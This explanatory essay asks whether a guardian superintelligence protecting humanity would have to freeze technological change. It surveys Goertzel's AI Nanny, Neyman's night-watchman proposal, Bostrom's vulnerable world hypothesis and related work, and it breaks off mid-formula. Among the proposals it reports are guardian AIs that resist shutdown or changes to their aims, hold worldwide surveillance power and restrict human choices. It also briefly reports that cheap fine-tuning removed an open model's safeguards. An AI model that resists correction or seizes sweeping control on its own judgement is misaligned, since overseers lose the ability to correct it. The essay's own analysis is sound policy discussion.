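# Whether Protecting Humanity Under Powerful AI Requires Freezing Human Technological Change

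## What would it mean to protect humanity by freezing its technology?

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Some people who expect one to arrive have proposed making it a guardian AI, with the narrow job of protecting humanity from catastrophe while leaving people to run their own affairs. But people who run their own affairs will keep inventing things, and one day they may invent something the guardian cannot handle. One way to prevent this is a freeze, a general halt to technological change.

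Suppose a guardian AI has kept the peace on Earth for thirty years. It has turned back an invasion and caught a man growing a lethal virus in his garage, but most of the time nobody notices it. Then a university laboratory, looking for a cheaper way to train its own AI models, comes within a few months of building a system that the guardian could not contain. The researchers mean no harm and may not know how close they are. What should the guardian be allowed to do? It could warn them, confiscate that one result, close the laboratory, or forbid that line of research worldwide. But thousands of other laboratories are working on other things, and if the guardian cannot tell which of them will produce the next unexpected danger, halting all research might seem the safe course.

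The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) answered a version of this worry in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* Someone had asked him how a guardian would recognise a technology smarter than itself and stop it in time. He replied that the guardian would be so much cleverer than people that its task would resemble supervising the creative projects of a room full of chimps. That works as long as the guardian stays far more intelligent than people. But Goertzel's design strongly inhibits the guardian from rapidly changing its own intelligence, so it would have to maintain its lead largely by holding people back.

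### The terms

In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) defines superintelligence more exactly, as a system that can rapidly learn to do far better than an intelligent human at nearly all intellectual tasks. He excludes tasks that humans already do nearly as well as possible, such as tic-tac-toe, and treats poetry as a borderline case because "better" is partly a matter of taste.

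A guardian AI need not be that strong. Goertzel wanted one that was only mildly superhuman, perhaps as far above people as people are above apes. Alexey Turchin, in *Narrow AI Nanny*, thinks even that would be hard to control, and looks for the simplest AI that could still monitor the whole world and stop anyone from building a superintelligence. The job is what makes any of these a guardian. (Goertzel's version would also help to abolish disease and scarcity, which strains the definition a little.)

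Other writers would set aside a place for people. *Sanctuary for Humans* proposes reserving the Earth or the solar system for humans alone. In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Seth Baum and Andrea Owe (2022) propose preserving Earth and its vicinity for humans and other existing life, and devoting the rest of the cosmos to producing as much moral value as possible. Each of these is a protected human sphere, a territory or area of life where humans make the decisions and stronger powers stay out. Child-rearing or the criminal courts could also be such a sphere.

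The guardian and the sphere both have to preserve self-determination, the ability of a person or a people to decide how to live, including which technologies to take up or refuse. The presence of a stronger mind does not automatically remove that ability. *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* compares this to physics: the physical world carries out everything a person does, yet the person still has agency, because agency requires only that people keep their own influence over what they do. A guardian could foresee the laboratory's work without interfering with that influence, but closing the laboratory would interfere with it.

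Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, that nobody can change any more. *Here Are The Pathways* uses a looser definition, which requires only that it stay stable for centuries or longer. AI could make lock-in far easier to achieve. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities) would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals, without error, far into the future. A guardian whose instructions nobody could amend would be a clear example of lock-in.

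An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity or the permanent loss of most of its potential, so one could occur even if everybody survived.

Finally, technological change has three parts: invention, adoption and spread. Nuclear weapons show that a technique can be invented without being adopted, and adopted without spreading quickly. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard proposed thermonuclear bombs salted with cobalt, and projected that a small number of them could make the whole world uninhabitable. As far as Nielsen knows, nobody has built one. Several states did adopt the ordinary atomic bomb, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, counted only nine nuclear-armed states more than seventy years after Hiroshima. Bostrom would also discourage research into laser isotope separation, a technique that could make bomb fuel easier to produce, which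 would limit invention itself. Such limits have to come early because, as he puts it, "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." In the laboratory case, the guardian could let the researchers finish their theory but forbid them to run the system. Whether that would be enough depends on how easily somebody else could run it.

### Five kinds of limit

A guardian, or a government, has a good deal of room between doing nothing and ending invention for good.

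| Limit | What it stops | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Selective restriction | Named technologies or uses; the rest stays free | A country bans leaded petrol and goes on selling cars |
| Rising ceiling | Anything above a set level of capability; the level rises as safeguards improve | A road authority raises a speed limit once the crash barriers are up |
| Delay of irreversible steps only | Whatever nobody could undo afterwards | A council lets the owner of an old house repaint it at will, but makes her wait a year before demolishing it |
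| Freeze for a term | All technological change, until a date or until some condition holds | A bank forbids changes to its software over the Christmas shopping season |
| Permanent freeze | All technological change, for ever | A museum village fixes its date at 1900 and never admits anything later |

The order is only rough. A selective ban can last for ever, and a freeze can last a week.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues for a selective restriction, though a very broad one. He would block the development of AGI and superintelligence and have people build other kinds of AI instead. Eric Neyman (2025), in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, proposes a ceiling that rises. His guardian superintelligence would prevent the construction of rivals but keep improving itself, so that the level it considers safe for other AIs could go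 up. It would also stop countries from claiming large parts of space too early, and open those parts to claims over time. This rule would delay an irreversible step while leaving most of what people do on Earth alone.

Goertzel's guardian must hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number he admits is somewhat arbitrary. Until then, it would prevent only those technologies that threatened its ability to do its work, and he expects research to continue throughout that period. His plan therefore lies somewhere between a temporary freeze and a selective restriction with an end date. *Nanny AI*, a short reference entry on his idea, also lists the options of keeping the guardian in control until certain conditions hold or permanently.

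A temporary freeze may also fail to end on time. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a short period of entrenchment, such as that of a world government's leaders, turns into a longer one. Similarly, the administrators of a twenty-year freeze could use that time to arrange its renewal.

The clearest picture of a permanent freeze comes from a hypothetical scenario. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve possible futures from *Life 3.0*, a book by the physicist Max Tegmark. In one, a "Gatekeeper" superintelligence has the sole goal of preventing the creation of another superintelligence while interfering as little as possible. Helper robots abound and human-machine cyborgs exist, yet "technological progress is forever stymied". Even a selective restriction can therefore lead to a permanent freeze.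 The Gatekeeper bans only one thing, but most further progress would presumably have required another superintelligence.

### The argument for a halt

The case for stopping invention altogether runs as follows.

1. Protection must last. A guardian that succeeds for fifty years and then fails has only postponed the disaster.
2. If people go on inventing, they will in time produce something that defeats the protection.
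3. The dangerous inventions cannot be picked out in advance.
4. So invention as a whole must stop.

Nielsen gives some support to the demand that protection last. He thinks a civilisation has to solve the problem of its own safety again and again, and that any successors to humanity would face the same problem with their own successors. But this also suggests a reply to premise 1. Lasting safety might come from a series of arrangements, each replacing the one before, so no single arrangement would have to hold forever against everything people could invent. Goertzel makes a related reply, that a nanny watches over children only until they grow up.

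Bostrom gives the usual argument for premise 2. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey, but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives, including a few who would destroy everything. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

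Even if he is right, premise 2 needs further support. The hypothesis concerns a world with weak policing and weak global governance, and a guardian AI would presumably fix both weaknesses. The argument for a halt therefore also depends on the claim that invention will eventually defeat the guardian. A rising ceiling directly challenges this claim, since a guardian that improves faster than the threats it guards against never falls behind. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* raises a different objection, that some inventions counter the dangers of others, so the order of discovery matters. If so, a halt at the wrong moment could leave people with a dangerous invention and no defense against it.

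Nielsen has a good example for the claim that nobody can spot the dangerous inventions beforehand. In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the 6 its designers expected. They had wrongly believed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would be inert. Nielsen also argues more generally that a deep enough understanding of nature always has both good and bad uses. For example, gene therapy needs viruses that can evade the immune system, and biologists who learn how to make them also learn something about making a worse virus.

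Anyone who favours selective restriction has to reject premise 3, or at least weaken it. Bostrom does so by extending his urn metaphor: the balls might have different textures, and the texture might be a clue to the colour. The dangers of bioweapons and of cheaper ways to enrich uranium are easy to foresee, so the strong reading of premise 3, on which no dangerous invention can be recognised early, is false. But the argument needs only a weaker reading, on which at least one dangerous invention will go unrecognised and that one is enough to cause a catastrophe. Castle Bravo supports the weaker reading for human scientists, but it is poor evidence about a guardian that understands nuclear physics much better than they did.

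One can also accept all three premises without accepting the conclusion, because a guardian could let people invent things but control what they build. How well this works depends on the invention. Bostrom imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The idea alone would be dangerous there, because anyone who heard it could build a bomb. A guardian would have far more time to stop an invention that takes a large factory to build.

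### Necessary, possible, desirable

The argument above concerns only whether lasting protection requires a freeze, not whether anyone could or should carry one out. If a freeze were necessary but impossible, humanity would have no lasting protection. It might be reasonable to accept more danger if a freeze were necessary and possible but still not worth having.

Goertzel thinks halting technology is not feasible, at least in today's world. He wrote that if the United States gave up AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would most likely see an opportunity rather than an example to follow. *A Path to Human Autonomy* quotes an older, blunter version of this view, that laws against such machines merely ensure that someone else gets them first. Both arguments apply to rival powers with no authority over them. A guardian with worldwide surveillance would be such an authority,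 so the system that prompts the argument for a freeze might also be the first thing able to enforce one.

Whether a freeze is desirable is a question of value, and Goertzel treats it as one. His case for a guardian has five premises, four of which he calls empirical. The other, which he calls normative, is that a permanent or very long constraint on new technologies is undesirable. Bostrom goes further, writing that completely stopping technological development is "hardly realistic" and that, if people managed it, the permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He still favours holding back particular dangerous lines of work. The force of his objection depends on what one thinks the future would otherwise contain, and a person who wanted only safe and decent lives for people on Earth might regret a freeze much less.

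### Imposed and chosen limits

It also matters who decides. In the Gatekeeper scenario, a machine imposes the halt. Conn's list also includes two futures in which humans bring it about, "1984" (a surveillance state bans certain kinds of AI research) and "Reversion" (society returns to an Amish-style, pre-technological life). A community that rejects a technology because its members would rather live without it is exercising self-determination, while a guardian that takes the same technology away is overriding it, even if the resulting way of life looks the same.

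Some cases are mixed. A majority may vote for a freeze that a minority detests. A people may freely appoint a guardian and then find that it forbids things they never thought to discuss. And whoever chooses a permanent freeze also chooses it for people not yet born. An example Neyman gives about claims to space applies here too. Suppose that in 1700 England had given the other major powers parts of Canada in exchange for the whole Milky Way outside the Earth. Neyman thinks nobody today should honour such a treaty, because the powers of 1700 did not speak for later generations and had no idea how much they were giving away. Both objections apply to a generation that votes to end invention permanently. They have much less force against one that votes to stop for twenty years, provided the freeze actually ends on time.

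## Why might a protector have to stop people inventing things?

A guardian AI might stop people from inventing things for three reasons. An invention could kill a large part of humanity. People could build a second superintelligence strong enough to defeat the guardian. Or some groups could adopt every useful technology and outgrow the groups that refuse, until people as they are now have no place left, even though nobody attacked them. These reasons call for restrictions of very different scope.

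### Inventions that could devastate civilisation

The danger argument starts from Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, that continued invention will by default devastate civilisation. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or world economic output falling by more than half for over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll is more than double that of both World Wars and the Spanish flu combined. He describes four ways this devastation could happen.

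| Type | How the devastation comes about | Example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few individuals can cause it | Nuclear bombs made from household materials | Police who can see and stop every attempt |
| 2a | Powerful states gain a strong incentive to destroy | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer | An authority above the states |
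| 2b | Huge numbers of people each do a little damage for their own benefit | A climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide | A worldwide rule on use |
| 0 | Responsible people go ahead with something that carries a hidden risk | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into strange matter | Finding the risk beforehand |

In the first type, the danger depends on both how easy the weapon is to make and how much it destroys. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a germ that kills billions in that year, civilisation would probably not last long, because somebody would do it. Bostrom calls people who would do this the "apocalyptic residual", and they do exist. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) cites a historian's account that police found the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo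 with enough sarin to kill more than four million people. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of such people might cut the risk of the first type by only 5 or 10 per cent, since one person is enough with the worst weapons.

He therefore turns to surveillance and global governance. In his illustration, the "High-tech Panopticon", everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones around the neck. Software flags suspicious behaviour, and an officer watches the feed and can send the police. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. A global authority would keep states from attacking one another and from opting out of the monitoring.

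Bostrom does not recommend building a global surveillance system, and he admits that it could entrench a despot. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that a global surveillance state might even increase the risk of extinction. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, suspects there are other solutions, but asks whether people could design surveillance that prevents catastrophes and leaves them at least as free as they are today.

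But Bostrom's two remedies are a substitute for a freeze. He writes that together they would stabilise most vulnerabilities, "making it safe to continue scientific and technological development". A guardian AI could carry out both remedies and also enforce the narrower restrictions he favours, such as having a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA instead of letting anybody own a synthesis machine. As it stands, his argument supports heavy surveillance and selective restriction.

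The argument for going further is that surveillance does not work in every case. It does not help with the last row of the table if the physicists, the police and the guardian all believe that the experiment is safe. Narrow bans can also show people where to look. Bostrom imagines a government that learns of an easy way to make nuclear bombs and closes every physics department without saying why. The expelled students would try to guess the reason, and some of them would guess right. A ban on all research would not give them that clue.

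### How well would the guardian have to recognise danger?

Suppose, for illustration, that people go on to make 1,000 inventions, and each independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of being ruinous. The chance that at least one is ruinous is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63 per cent. If the protector has a filter that catches 99 per cent of ruinous inventions, the chance that at least one gets through drops to about 1 per cent.

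A guardian that could not tell dangerous inventions from harmless ones could also reach 1 per cent, but only by blocking 990 of the 1,000 at random, which is very nearly a freeze. The case for a freeze therefore depends on how bad a guardian would be at recognising dangerous inventions. False alarms also matter. A filter that wrongly stops 5 per cent of harmless inventions deprives people of about 50 of them, and one that wrongly stops 90 per cent leaves people little better off than a freeze would.

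Even with a good filter, the total risk keeps rising if the filter never improves. With a filter that stops 99 per cent of ruinous inventions, the risk is back to 63 per cent after 100,000 inventions. But if the share it misses halved with every further thousand inventions, the total risk would level off at about 2 per cent, however long people went on inventing. A rising ceiling relies on the same idea.

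Real inventions are not independent. Bostrom pictures elastic bands between the balls in his urn, so that pulling out one drags others along. Suppose the 1,000 inventions come in 100 groups of ten, and each group is either entirely ruinous or entirely harmless. With the same 0.1 per cent chance for each invention, the overall risk falls from 63 per cent to just under 10 per cent. The guardian could also close a whole field without judging each result in it. But its mistakes might cluster too, and if it misjudged a field, it would let everything in that field through.

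The astronomer Milan Ćirković is hopeful about how good the filter could be. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he objects that Bostrom treats invention as an almost random draw. He wants researchers to map which technologies lead to which, so that people can identify the black balls and avoid inventing them. He compares this to car repair. A modern car has tens of thousands of parts, but a good mechanic can find the fault by using a rough mental map of what each group of parts does.

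The comparison makes the proposal look a little better than it is, because mechanics learn from cars that have already broken down and nobody has ruined civilisations to study. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and deserts of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Fire would be almost unknown there. Yet somebody with a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the whole desert alight, because burning magnesium breaks down carbon dioxide and frees more oxygen. (He has made only basic checks of the chemistry.) The inhabitants would have no reason to suspect this until they had learned a lot of chemistry, and after that anyone could start the fire. To put this danger on Ćirković's map, a guardian would have to do the dangerous chemistry itself and keep the results secret.

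Scientists have a mixed record of foreseeing the dangers of their work. Nielsen recounts that in the 2000s, researchers accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed every vaccinated mouse. More recently, biologists working towards mirror bacteria, whose molecules would all be mirror images of the normal ones, recognised that immune systems might not detect these bacteria. They published a warning and gave up the work before anybody had made any.

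### Harmless inventions that become dangerous together

Screening inventions one at a time will miss dangers that arise only when inventions are combined. A thousand inventions make 499,500 pairs. If each pair has a one-in-a-million chance of being ruinous, the chance that at least one is ruinous is about 39 per cent. With 2,000 inventions it is about 86 per cent, because doubling the inventions roughly quadruples the pairs. A superintelligence might be able to check half a million pairs, but a thousand inventions also make about 166 million groups of three.

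Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* describes a slower version, in which beneficial and mildly harmful inventions pile up until civilisation depends on too many things. If a system needs all of its *N* parts, and each part *i* fails independently with probability *F<sub>i</sub>*, the whole fails with probability 1 − (1 − *F*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *F*<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − *F<sub>N</sub>*). A system with ten parts that each fail 1 per cent of the time fails almost 10 per cent of the time. A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could borrow from the neighbours when something went wrong. A modern farm may need satellites, specialised chips and a distant server that controls the irrigation. If the server fails, the neighbours may be unable to help because they depend on it too.

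This is probably the best safety argument for a general freeze, because no single invention is to blame and so there is no particular one to ban, but it is still not a very good one. Existing inventions can also combine, and a freeze would leave them all in place. Most combinations do no harm until somebody builds them or comes to rely on them, so a protector could limit adoption without restricting invention. Manheim also says that his hypothesis fails if people learn to anticipate such failures easily, and a superintelligence might be good at that.

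How much a guardian must restrict invention depends on how well it recognises danger. If it does this well, it can block only the dangerous inventions. If its judgement is still improving, a limit that it raises over time fits better, or perhaps a temporary freeze while it learns. Danger justifies a permanent freeze only if the guardian judges badly and will never get much better.

### Power, whoever holds it

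Nielsen thinks the main danger of superintelligence is the power it confers, rather than the usual worry that it will escape human control. An AI under perfect human control is as dangerous as an uncontrolled one if it helps a cult design a virus. Building refusals into models does not solve this, because other people can remove them or build models without them. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents.

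On this view, the danger comes from deep knowledge of nature itself, because its good uses always come with bad ones. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought in 1955 that helpful and harmful techniques were so closely related that nobody could ever "separate the lions from the lambs". If that were literally true, no filter could block only the harmful ones. But von Neumann did not call for a halt. He thought people could achieve only relative safety, through a long series of small, correct decisions.

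Nielsen calls his worst case a dominant recipe for ruin. A recipe for ruin is a cheap, simple set of instructions that an ordinary person could follow to do catastrophic damage, and a dominant one is extremely hard to defend against, whatever else people have invented. His example is an easy way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he considers logically possible but implausible. He thinks the only protection would be to suppress the branches of science that lead to such a recipe. That would restrict much more than a ban on a weapon, but it would still apply only to some branches of science.

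His argument also applies to the guardian. If knowledge is dangerous whoever holds it, a guardian that stops everyone else's research but continues its own becomes the most dangerous holder. One could freeze the guardian too, but then its filter would never improve.

### Can defence keep pace?

Nielsen says the best sceptical response to his worries is that people can deal with each new danger as it appears, as they did when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. He expects this to work well in the short term, but doubts it will keep working once superintelligence speeds up discovery, because institutions may not adapt in time.

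*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives a mathematical reason for more optimism. Suppose large organisations use the newest science, while small groups, including malicious ones, lag *T* years behind. If capabilities grow at a rate *g* a year, the large organisations are ahead by a factor of (1 + *g*)<sup>*T*</sup>. With a lag of 20 years, that factor is about 1.5 at 2 per cent growth and 2.7 at 5 per cent. Faster science therefore widens the defenders' lead. In this model a freeze would be a mistake, because the small groups would eventually catch up.

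The model also allows for AI that immediately gives small groups a fraction *x* of the newest capabilities. Faster science still helps the defenders unless *x* is 1, but their capability can no longer exceed 1/*x* times that of the small groups. If *x* is one half, the defenders never have more than twice the small groups' capability, however fast science moves, and that may not be enough when an attacker needs to succeed only once.

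Defense is difficult in biology. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that a cure takes a long time to develop, while an engineered pathogen starts copying itself as soon as it is released. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity. Software is more promising for defenders. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes how Google used AI to find a flaw in the database engine SQLite that human reviewers had missed, and fixed it before release. But defenders have to spend money on this work, because attackers will win if they are the only ones investing.

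*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defence alone, because defence would have to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction. But a guardian could also restrict invention in the fields where attackers have the advantage and leave the others open. The uneven balance between attack and defence is therefore a reason to restrict invention selectively rather than treat it all alike.

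### A second superintelligence

People who are free to invent might build a rival to the guardian. Nielsen expects that unless one organisation with an obedient superintelligence "rises to totalitarian dominance", others will build their own, and their aims will conflict. Bostrom mentions a related problem, in which the leading developer must either launch an AI before it is safe or give up the lead to somebody more reckless. If a guardian arrived first and then let people build whatever they liked, this race could start again. If the guardian lost, people would also lose its protection against viruses, bombs and other threats.

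The claim that invention will eventually defeat the guardian is most plausible when the invention is a rival AI. But the guardian knows in advance to look for rival AIs, so it does not need to predict which unknown inventions will be ruinous. The risk of rivalry therefore supports a selective restriction on AI. If the guardian keeps improving, the limit on AI capability could rise too, as in Neyman's night-watchman proposal.

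The restriction could still become very broad. If training a rival AI takes a data centre the size of a town, the guardian can watch data centres. But if a student could one day do it on a laptop, the guardian would have to control laptops or the theory behind the training. It might also have to restrict human enhancement. Some people hope that brain implants or genetic changes would let humans keep up with AI. Nielsen replies that greater intelligence brings access to the same catastrophic technologies, whether it is biological or artificial. A guardian that accepted this would have to limit how intelligent people could make themselves, though it could still let them invent better crops, medicines and bridges.

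### Being outgrown

The competition argument applies even if nobody builds a weapon or a rival. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each piece of land, so there were more of them. They tended to win when the two groups fought over land, and over thousands of years hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming.

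In one of his speculative scenarios, digital minds become the world's main inhabitants. They can copy themselves and edit their own characters, so the versions that work hardest multiply and the rest dwindle. A community of ordinary humans living alongside them might keep all its legal rights and still matter less each year.

Assadi names three conditions that could each, in principle, prevent such a future:

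- a world government that bans practices which give an advantage but which people do not want;
- strong coordination among many separate powers, which agree not to use them;
- a strong defensive advantage, which lets each group ignore its competitors and live as it likes.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable when there is no world government, no strong coordination and no strong defensive advantage, it is at least as likely as all three being missing. Someone might estimate a 70 per cent chance of no world government, a 60 per cent chance of no strong coordination in that case, and an 80 per cent chance of no strong defensive advantage if both are missing. Multiplying these gives a minimum probability of about 34 per cent. Assadi does not argue for any particular figure, but he argues that anyone who dismisses the possibility has to be very confident that at least one of the three conditions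 will hold.

Without any of them, competition would require the widest limit. A filter for dangerous inventions would be useless, because a perfectly safe invention can also give its users an advantage. The guardian would have to stop everyone from adopting almost anything useful, since even a single group that carried on would gain on the rest.

But a guardian could supply the defensive advantage itself. For a long time the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands faced no competition from farmers, because no farmers had ships that could reach them. A guardian could protect a community in the same way, whatever its neighbours invented. It would have to guard against more than invasion, because richer neighbours could buy up the land and the community's children might leave. Rules about who may own land there would deal with the buying without stopping any invention.

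A freeze also might not end the competition. Assadi observes that many practices survive although they seem to put countries at a disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. One explanation he offers is that technology changes conditions too fast for any single way of life to win out. If technology stood still, the most competitive way of life would have time to spread everywhere. Groups that had the most children or worked the longest hours could slowly displace the others with the tools they already had.

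With a guardian in place, then, competition is a reason for two narrower limits. The guardian could restrict technologies that let a group multiply without bound, such as self-copying digital minds, and it could delay irreversible steps, such as permanent claims to land or space.

Assadi is wary of world government as a remedy because it could become a global tyranny. He quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who observed that a world government could let its economy and science stagnate without falling behind anybody. Its rulers would also find "Avoid all change" easier to follow than a rule against only the changes that threatened their power. A government set up to protect people from competition might therefore freeze technology for its own benefit, even when their safety did not require it.

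## How would a guardian AI decide what people may build?

Two people have sketched in some detail the instructions a guardian would need. Goertzel's "AI Nanny" of 2011 would be mildly superhuman, stay that way, and stop people from building anything that could defeat it. In July 2025 Eric Neyman, who works on aligning AI (getting it to do what its makers intend), proposed a "night watchman" in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. The night watchman would keep growing more capable so that it could safely let other people's AIs do the same.

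Neither guardian would restrict an ordinary invention such as a better bicycle. The two designs differ most in how they would respond to someone who wants to build an AI nearly as powerful as the guardian.

### Goertzel's nanny

The nanny would draw on online and physical surveillance systems across the world. It would also control a huge number of robots and be connected to robot factories, self-driving cars and automation systems in homes and other buildings. If it found a forbidden laboratory, it could probably lock the doors and cut the power without sending anyone.

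Goertzel gives his AI nanny several goals, and the one that matters most to inventors is to stop people from developing anything that could keep it from achieving the rest. This rule protects people indirectly, by protecting the nanny's work, which includes abolishing disease and involuntary death. It clearly covers a rival AI or an engineered plague. It might also cover things that would hurt nobody by themselves, such as unbreakable encryption, since the nanny relies on surveillance, or a household robot that ignores outside commands. The nanny would have to forbid more if people could interfere with its work more easily.

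Two other goals would restrain it. It would be strongly inhibited from any action whose outcome a large majority of people would reject if they knew of it in advance. It would also have to stay open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it is misreading its instructions. Goertzel does not rank the goals, and they could easily conflict. If four fifths of humanity wanted unbreakable encryption, the nanny would have a mandate to block it despite being inhibited from overriding so large a majority.

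The design's oddest feature is the limit the guardian places on its own intelligence. Goertzel's reason is that nobody knows how to make an AI keep its goals while it radically rewrites itself. He would rather have a guardian that stays fairly limited than one that becomes brilliant and changes its goals.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon doubted that this makes the task much easier. *Nanny AI* reports their suggestion that programming a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a Friendly AI, one that reliably serves human values even when it is vastly smarter than people. Goertzel's own list gives them some support. To predict what a strong majority would oppose, the nanny needs an accurate model of what billions of people care about, which is a good part of what makes Friendly AI hard. But the nanny does not have to preserve those values through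 thousands of rounds of redesigning itself. If Muehlhauser and Salamon are right, there is little point in limiting the guardian, because its makers will already have done most of the work needed to build something better.

Goertzel acknowledges that the handover after 200 years could go wrong. If the hard problems are still unsolved by then, he suggests launching the nanny again for another couple of centuries, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for giving up control. If people solve them after only 20 years, they would still have to wait the other 180. He thinks they could tolerate this because a nanny that worked well would keep them alive and fairly happy. He answers only "Oops" to the possibility that somebody notices a fatal flaw in the whole approach shortly after the launch.

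Goertzel also considered a nanny that never hands over control. The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested that if no singularity (a runaway growth of machine intelligence) occurs in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is that humanity or human-level AI will have abandoned the effort. In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), Goertzel argued that a nanny could plausibly cause this, and that its builders might design it either to delay the singularity or to forestall it "eternally". A temporary nanny gives researchers a deadline and a reason to study what should come next. If the nanny were permanent, nobody could ever test their conclusions by building anything smarter than it.

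### Neyman's night watchman

The philosopher Robert Nozick popularised the idea of a night-watchman state, the smallest government that can still keep the peace. It protects people from violence and theft and preserves its own monopoly on force, for example by dismantling militias, but it does not provide a social safety net. Neyman applies this idea to a guardian AI, which would police states roughly as Nozick's state polices citizens. National police would still handle ordinary murders.

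He imagines that the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence and expect to get there within a year or two, and that engineers have basically worked out how to align it. A treaty between the two countries could then centre on a night watchman. The major powers would first agree on its written duties, then inspect how it was built to check that it had learned those duties and that nobody had hidden a back door in it.

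The night watchman's main duty would be to prevent invasions, genocides and large-scale bioterror. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the night watchman would tell Russia that the invasion was going to fail. If Russia went ahead, the night watchman would destroy the weapons without injuring anybody. It would need to watch the world closely enough to notice these threats in time. Neyman thinks this is easy for armies and a little trickier for bioterrorists.

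He wants the surveillance to be minimally intrusive. In *Security without dystopia*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2024) proposes doing this through "structured transparency", which means controlling exactly what information flows to whom. A monitoring system could look for signs of bioterror or a rogue AI while redacting other material, limiting the number of searches and filtering out improper ones. A commenter on Neyman's post added that an AI inspector could forget everything irrelevant it saw in a laboratory, which no human inspector can do. Another commenter replied that people would have no reason to believe this by default, and that governments would be tempted to use the same searches for other purposes later.

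The greatest threat to the night watchman is another superintelligence. The night watchman would either prevent a training run that might produce one or audit the new AI to make sure it would never do the things the night watchman exists to prevent. An audit might require extensive oversight of the training.

The analogy with Nozick's minimal state is weaker here. Such a state can break up a militia and leave the local hospital alone, because the hospital is not a military threat. But an AI capable enough to cure most cancers may also be capable enough to help win a war, so a guardian AI concerned only with force would still have to inspect medical research.

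Neyman makes it one of the guardian's duties to improve itself or build stronger successors with the same aims, so that these restrictions don't become permanent. He takes no position on where the guardian would get the resources, though he suggests it might earn them by taking part in the economy.

Several of the night watchman's other duties have little to do with ordinary peacekeeping. It would enforce the delay on claims to space, by blocking countries' probes if necessary. It would prevent lock-in, including dictatorships that use AI to make themselves permanent. It would also forbid extortion in negotiations between countries. One commenter thought these additions were unnecessary and would put off governments that might have accepted a guardian with a smaller job. But the rule about space has a security purpose, because a group that settled far enough away could build whatever it liked.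 Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) extends Nozick's idea to this problem, with superintelligent surveillance on the probes themselves to prevent what it calls "galactic anarchy".

The night watchman would also resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures agreed before its launch. Neyman thinks that changing its duties or retiring it should require a consensus of the world's major powers. He would not name those powers in the treaty, because the United States and China may no longer matter much in a hundred years. He suggests that something like a court, staffed by people, AIs or people with AI assistance, could settle disputes about what the existing duties mean. Alternatively, the night watchman could simulate a particular panel of people and do what they would have agreed on.

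### The same idea in 2022

After writing his proposal, Neyman learned that Drexler and the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple had been thinking about a very similar idea in 2022, under almost the same name. *boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality* collects what Dalrymple wrote about it, starting with posts on Twitter that August. He wanted a "night watchman Singleton", a single AI with supreme power that would ensure a baseline of security for its citizens and do nothing else. The citizens might include AIs as well as humans. He thought everybody could have their own AI if, and only if, this guardian kept them from going to war. He acknowledged that a single breakdown in the guardian could be the end for everyone.

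Dalrymple was more exact than Neyman about what the guardian should want. It would look at how badly each citizen's boundaries have been violated and how far each falls short of a basic share of natural resources, and it would judge the world by the worst case. If *b<sub>i</sub>* is the score of citizen *i* for boundaries and *r<sub>i</sub>* the score for resources, both zero at best and negative otherwise, one way to write its goal is to maximise

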